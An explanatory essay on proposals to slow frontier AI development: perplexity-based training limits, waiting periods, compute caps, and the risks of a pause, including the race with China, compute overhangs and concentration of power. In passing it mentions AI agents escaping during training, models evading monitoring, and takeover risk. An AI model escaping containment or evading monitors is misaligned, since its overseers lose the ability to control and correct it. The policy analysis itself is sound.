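OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would combine a number with a safety condition. Pachocki suggested basing the number on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text.

Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the" and gives the actual next word, "mat", a probability of one half. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. If it gives the word after that a probability of one eighth, it is in effect choosing among eight. Perplexity is the geometric mean of those numbers, here √(2 × 8) = 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

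Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI methods only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict huge amounts of data. If so, better prediction should warn of new abilities before anyone has thought to test for them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

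Unlike a limit on training compute, a perplexity limit would not weaken as algorithms improved, because it would apply to any model with low enough perplexity, however little compute was used to train it. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers it to a limit on compute alone for this reason.

It would also apply to pretraining loss, which is now changing fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. The data come from only 13 models and a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced the sharp change in rate,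 though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Kaplan welcomed the data but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
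|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. This is the strongest of the three objections, because the gap is large and the perplexity figures come from OpenAI. Pachocki had acknowledged the problem and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements.

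Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

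Even honestly reported figures can mislead, because models predict tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although the whole word still has a probability of 1/16. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit. A third party could fix this by testing every company's models on the same text and calculating the loss per character.

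Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also says companies could spend the time looking for better ways to train models, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

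Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit would not stop research from becoming fully automated. They would still welcome it as a first standard, and would add a limit on pretraining research itself. Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the most direct measure of recursive self-improvement, but also the hardest to obtain.

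### Which measures slow the loop?

The delays in the table are rough medians for different milestones, so small differences between them mean little.

| Measure | What it restricts | Estimated delay | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of each new model in research | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Slows every generation |
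| Wait of 14 days | The same | 2 weeks and 4 weeks | Slows every generation a little |
| Six-week pretraining delay | The start of one training run | 2 to 3 days | Slows one stage, once |
| Research compute cap of 15% | AI researchers, experiments and training | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Slows every stage |
| Capability gate | Models without enough evidence of safety | Anything from none to many years | Stops the loop only if it covers internal use |
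| Perplexity limit | Pretraining past a certain level | Depends on the limit and on progress in post-training | Stops one stage |

Waiting periods and research compute caps are the best candidates for slowing recursive self-improvement. A perplexity limit could be a useful addition, particularly if pretraining continues to improve as fast as it has in 2026, but it would not be enough alone because it leaves too many other ways to improve models. A capability gate may be the best way to decide when restrictions should end, once researchers have better evidence to base it on.

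Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the waiting period he recommends would add less than six months, while a 15% cap would add about a year. Larsen and Dean expect even that year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

A government could also use both measures, since a cap limits how much research a company does and a waiting period limits which models do it. In the three-model example, the 60-day wait adds 30 days per model even if a cap has already made all the research four times slower, so most of the waiting period's delay would come on top of the cap's.

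## Could a pause make things worse?

A pause could hand the lead to a careless rival, let unused computing power pile up, delay cures for diseases, or give too much power to whoever enforces it. How serious these dangers are depends mostly on who stops and what they stop doing. The worry about rivals is strongest when one company stops alone. A pause that everyone has to obey raises the most concern about the enforcer's power.

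### When only one company stops

Anthropic expects that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. It also warns that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors catch up".

Leads in AI are short, so a company that pauses alone runs a serious risk of being overtaken. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding from May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading company stopped for six months and open models kept improving at the same pace, it would restart two months behind them. Its closest rivals would probably have passed it much earlier.

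This calculation may be too pessimistic. Followers can learn from a leader's outputs and published methods until they catch up, but then they have to find improvements themselves, which is slower. The leader may also have better models that it has not released.

A company with a lead can slow down until its rivals catch up, which *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls "burning a lead". A four-month lead gives it at most four extra months. The company could instead drop out of the race and put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use, but the remaining companies would keep taking the same risks. A national law that slowed every domestic company would solve part of this problem. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such laws than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic overall. Governments already require proof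 of safety for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its competitor does. If the competitor is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But suppose the chance falls to 10% if neither rushes. A country that rushed alone would then raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which would be hard to justify by the advantage it would have if humanity survived.

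These are the incentives of an assurance game, so a coordinated pause could hold even though a unilateral one would fail. The main exception is a government that doesn't believe in the danger. If it put the risk at 1% no matter what anyone did, it would race even if everyone else stopped. Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too.

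### The race with China

Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A badly designed pause could give an authoritarian government a lasting military and economic advantage, even if it also reduced the risk of losing control of AI. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

China is far behind in chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

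Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than you would expect from these figures. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the four-month gap is also roughly how far China is behind the United States. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese access to American computing power through data centres abroad. If so, Chinese companies can use more computing power than Huawei's output alone would provide.

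If American companies stopped, better algorithms would gradually make up for China's shortage of chips. Carlsmith uses an older estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could do so in about four and a half. If algorithmic efficiency instead improves sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, those times would be about 15 months and two and a half years.

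The four-month gap is the safer guide to how soon China could catch up, because Chinese companies have already done better than their share of compute would predict. But even if China caught up during a pause, the United States would probably regain the lead if it restarted with ten times as many chips, because it could run far more AI researchers and experiments. The United States could therefore take the risk of pausing for a few months, but pausing for several years without China would be much riskier.

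Amodei would keep developing AI, but more slowly, while the United States sought coordination with China and kept its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz summarises his answer to the China objection by saying that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Lifland would pause first, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. So both men would accept some further development to stay ahead of China. They disagree mainly about what American companies should do during the talks.

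If the United States paused first, China would see it giving something up, which is more convincing than an offer to do so later. But China would also have a reason to prolong the talks while its companies caught up. Four months is very little time to negotiate an arms control agreement. If American companies kept going instead, dangerous models might arrive before any agreement, especially if research accelerated. The United States could reduce the risk of stalling by pausing for a few months at a time and renewing the pause only if the talks were progressing.

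### What would happen to the chips?

Even if everyone paused, progress could jump when the pause ended. Suppose companies stop improving their models but keep buying chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2022. At that rate, compute would double twice during a 14-month pause, leaving companies with four times as much. They could then train a much larger model and run four times as many AI researchers and experiments.

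The estimate has a 90% range of six to eight months, which would put the increase between about 3.4 and 5 times. Growth may also be slowing. More recent figures from Epoch AI show that the capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, it would roughly triple during the pause. But leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the rest of the industry's. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. At that rate, it would grow fivefold in 14 months.

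Even a fourfold increase in chips would not cancel the whole delay, because algorithms would also have improved without the pause. At the sixfold yearly rate, they would be about eight times as efficient after 14 months. Combined with four times the chips, this would be like having 32 times the training compute, or five doublings.

If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, companies would get two of those five doublings as soon as it ended but would still have to achieve the other three. That would preserve about eight months of the 14-month delay. If the pause covered only large training runs, companies could keep improving their algorithms and would get all five doublings when it ended, so very little of the delay would remain.

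The jump itself could also be dangerous. Carlsmith worries that such "overhangs" could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to the accumulated progress. A single new model might bring two doublings that people would otherwise have had 14 months to get used to.

Governments could prevent the jump by limiting chips during the pause or by restarting development gradually.

| Rule | Compute companies may use for frontier development after 14 months | Effect at the restart |
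|---|---|---|
| No limits | 4 times the original amount | A large jump |
| Chip stocks may double only every 14 months | 2 times | A smaller jump |
| No additions to chip stocks | The original amount | No jump from chips |
| No limit on chips, but a gradual restart | The original amount at first, then doubling every 3.5 months | Companies reach full use after another 14 months |

In the gradual restart, companies can at first use only a quarter of their chips for frontier development. Their total stock keeps doubling every seven months, but the amount they may use grows twice as fast and eventually catches up. Until then, they can use the other chips to serve customers or do safety research. The weakness of this plan is that companies would own the chips they needed for a better model, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for a faster schedule.

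Limiting how many chips companies hold is more reliable because they can't misuse chips they don't have. It would also leave fewer chips for hospitals, businesses and safety researchers. A country that imposed the limit alone would shrink the chip advantage that makes a short unilateral pause tolerable, so this rule is better suited to an international agreement.

### The cost of later cures

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease just a few years before a cure arrived. If a pause delayed such cures by a year, many people who could have lived would die.

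Carlsmith, drawing on a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares this loss of life with the benefit of a safer outcome. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce that probability for the lives saved to equal the lives lost.

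| Share of today's deaths that the delayed AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Someone who thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 15% should accept the delay in all three cases. Someone who puts the initial risk at 0.5% should reject the delay if AI would prevent every death, because even removing the risk completely would save only 40 million lives on average. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity rather than everyone, the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay would be ten times as large.

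The calculation also helps decide how long a pause should last. Suppose that the first year reduces the risk by five percentage points, the second by two and the third by half a point. The third year would be worthwhile if AI would prevent half of today's deaths, but not if it would prevent all of them. The best length depends on how fast the risk is falling, so a very high risk does not by itself justify a very long pause. Bostrom concludes that, for people alive today, a slowdown of more than a few years would generally do more harm than good.

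Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. On this view, the main drawback of delay is that it leaves civilisation exposed for longer to other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe superintelligence might reduce. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a pause is worth continuing as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for at least a few years. But a pause that had to continue until someone formally proved AI safe could easily last too long.

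Lost economic growth can make delay look more expensive. As an invented example, suppose AI would raise the world's growth rate from 3% to 10% a year. If it arrived a year late, output would be about 6% lower in every later year of that growth. Judged only by average income, the delay would have to reduce the chance of losing everything by roughly six percentage points to be worthwhile. But most people would much rather lose 6% of their income than take a 6% chance of dying with everyone else, so they would accept the delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

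A pause on new frontier models would also leave people free to use the existing ones. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities stay at today's level, because businesses are still early in adopting AI. In medicine, a pause would do little harm if today's models could already suggest more promising drugs than hospitals had time to test, but much more if finding the cures required more capable models.

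Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that, on the contrary, going slower could bring progress sooner: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Slower work might, for example, lead to fewer accidents. A company that works at full speed but loses three months a year to security incidents makes nine months' worth of progress. At 85% of full speed, without the incidents, it would make a little over ten. Such losses are realistic, since OpenAI twice interrupted its training in 2026 after its agents escaped. But this is an argument for pacing, or for a short pause that prevents a longer one, because frontier development makes no progress during a complete pause.

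### Who gets to keep going?

A government that can stop AI research can also choose whom to stop, so Chan and colleagues worry about favouritism. For example, a law might exempt national security work, and officials might then give all of that work to one company, which could pull far ahead while its competitors were paused.

Regulation does not have to concentrate power in this way. Carlsmith points out that America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. A waiting period that applies to every company would also leave officials less room for favouritism than a capability gate, which requires someone to judge each model.

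An international pause is more worrying because there is no neutral body to run it. To decide whether a new American model was safe, inspectors might need to study the methods behind it, and the US government would fear that they would pass those methods on to China. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their work into a single project or by letting one dominant country enforce the rules, but either would put enormous power in a few hands. Carlsmith considers this the most serious way a pause could backfire. Possible safeguards include dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing their decisions and setting dates when their powers expire.

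Unrestricted competition could also concentrate power, if one company or country used automated research to get far ahead. Letting the companies set the pace doesn't solve this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Even if his concern is genuine, a slowdown that preserved every company's position would preserve Anthropic's lead.

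In 2026, Jeremy Howard proposed a rule that would let everyone except the leader use the best model for frontier research. In the thread that Willison quotes, he said this would avoid "a dangerous power imbalance". *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by his organisation fast.ai, had argued that restricting access to powerful models would leave them to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them.

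Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B. Under Howard's rule, B could use A's best model in its research, while A would have to use an older one. B would probably overtake A and then face the same restriction. The companies would keep overtaking each other and the gap between them would stay small, but the best models would continue to improve. Howard's rule therefore protects better against one company's dominance than against recursive self-improvement.

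The rule would also be hard to apply. Companies already disagree about how to measure capability, and a leader could avoid the rule by keeping its best model secret. Giving everyone access to that model would spread dangerous abilities such as hacking, and Chinese companies would benefit unless the rule excluded them. A government that wanted to slow the whole field could combine a narrower version of the rule with a cap on research compute. The cap would slow every company, and the rule would make it harder for the leader to pull away.
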